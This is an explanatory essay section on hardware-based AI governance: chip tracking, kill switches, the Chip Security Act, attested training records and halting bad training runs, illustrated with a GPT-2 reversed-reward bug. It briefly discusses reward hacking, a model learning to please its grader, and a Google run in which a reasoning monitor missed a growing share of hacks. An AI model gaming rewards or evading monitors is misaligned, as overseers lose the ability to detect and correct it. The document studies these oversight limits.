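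One reason for such limits is that chips are much easier to control than software, because only a few companies make the advanced ones and nobody can copy them over the internet. Another is that inspectors can't visit every data centre. A limit on computation could also hold back the most capable models whatever their objectives, which may be a safety benefit.

NVIDIA opposes kill switches, which are built-in ways to disable a chip remotely. In a 2025 statement, the company argued that they would create a single point of failure for hackers and hostile governments to exploit. This objection is serious because thieves have stolen signing keys before, and a stolen kill-switch key might disable thousands of GPUs at once. The objection is weaker against location checks, which can report where a chip is but cannot switch it off.

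In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which NVIDIA belongs, also called the location-tracking requirements in a US bill "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". NVIDIA's technical staff apparently disagreed. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), citing MIT Technology Review, reports that they privately told Congressman Bill Foster, a cosponsor of the bill, that the company could track its chips. Foster said that NVIDIA never put this in writing.

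### The Chip Security Act

That bill, the Chip Security Act, is close to becoming law as part of the annual US defence bill. The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) published the defence bill's negotiated text on 8 December 2026. The text includes the act and two other bills on exports of chips and chipmaking machines, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (2026). The same article cites Bloomberg as reporting that Congress is on track to pass the new controls within days. The next steps are the House Rules Committee and then final votes in both chambers, according to Techkoll's *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina* (2026).

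The Chip Security Act is meant to stop the smuggling of advanced chips, mainly to China. A House committee approved a version in March 2026, and Rehman (2026), who has no legal training, quotes its main provisions in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*. Within a year of enactment, exported chips would need a "chip security mechanism" that can show whether someone has illegally diverted them. The mechanism can be hardware, firmware, software or a physical measure, and the Commerce Department decides which to require. Location signals would qualify, but so would periodic inspections of the buyer's premises, which need no change to the chip. Rehman sensibly points out that a buyer who expects an inspection can remove smuggled chips beforehand.

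None of these measures would have affected the reversed reward. The faulty run used the same chips in the same place as a correct run would have, and about the same amount of computation, so a location check or a licence would have had the same result for both.

In 2025 James Petrie and colleagues described a more ambitious proposal, *flexible hardware-enabled guarantees*, in which a secure processor beside the accelerator checks each job against rules that the parties have agreed on. One rule could require a reward function to pass a test on known good and bad examples before training starts. Hardware that enforced this rule could have stopped the reversed reward. But people would have to write the test, and they could make coding or design errors. The test also wouldn't detect a model that had learned to please its grader.

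### Signed records of training

Attestation could also help by proving how a company trained a model. The hardware would sign a record containing hashes of the training code, data, settings, starting weights and finished weights. An auditor could then confirm that the model on sale came from the code and data the company had disclosed. PAL\*M is one such proposal.

The company wouldn't have to hand over all its data. It could arrange the hashes in a *Merkle tree*, which combines them in pairs, then combines the results in pairs, and so on until one hash remains. The hardware signs that last hash. To prove that an item belongs to the record, the company reveals the item and one hash from each level of the tree. For the two million continuations in the GPT-2 experiment, that would be 21 hashes, or 672 bytes if each hash is 32 bytes long.

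A signed record would make Redwood's suggested audit much stronger. An outside auditor who asks for 100 random inputs to the reward function has to trust the company to provide real ones. With a signed record, the auditor could choose positions in the record at random and check that each input matched its hash. The auditor could also repeat part of the training and compare the resulting weights, as Yonadav Shavit proposed in 2023, if the software gives reproducible results. If the audit found a mistake, the records would show which other models had used the same code.

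A signed record still depends on the hardware's keys, which attackers have sometimes extracted. It also covers only the runs that a company chooses to record. The company could train another model on other machines and not mention it, unless the auditor could independently account for all the company's chips.

The record for the faulty GPT-2 run would have accurately identified the code with the reversed sign, the labellers' choices and the resulting model. An auditor who read the code might have found the mistake, but one who only checked the signatures would have approved the run. For the copied summaries, even the code would have looked right, so the auditor would have had to read the summaries and ask whether they were what the researchers wanted. Højmark and colleagues needed more than a record for their experiment, because they had to change the model's beliefs and observe what it did.

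### Stopping a run

Hardware can stop a bad training run. An operator can cut the power, and a chip that needs a licence to run would stop when the licence expired. Ziegler and colleagues later wished for something like Toyota's Andon cord, which any factory worker can pull to halt the production line. If a labeller had been able to stop the run, the model would not have been trained overnight to write offensive text.

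But someone or something has to notice the fault, and the usual automatic signs would have looked normal. The program was maximising the reversed reward, so the reversed reward should have risen steadily, as the correct reward does in a healthy run. A rule that stopped training whenever the reward fell would not have stopped this run. The labellers could have raised the alarm because they could read the text, but they would have been less help with the copied summaries, which they liked.

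Training can also make monitoring less reliable. In Google's run, a monitor that looked for hacking in the model's reasoning would have missed about one hack in nine at the beginning and more than one in three at the end.

Stopping a training run limits the damage but doesn't correct the cause. If a labeller had halted the GPT-2 run after 100 of its 1,950 batches, that would have prevented about 95% of the harmful updates. The weights would still have carried the effects of the first 100 batches, and the code would still have had the wrong sign. Restarting from the last checkpoint, as operators do after a hardware failure, wouldn't have helped, because that checkpoint would have held weights already trained on the reversed reward, and the same code would have kept training them in the same direction. The team had to correct the code and start again from weights saved before the bug took effect.
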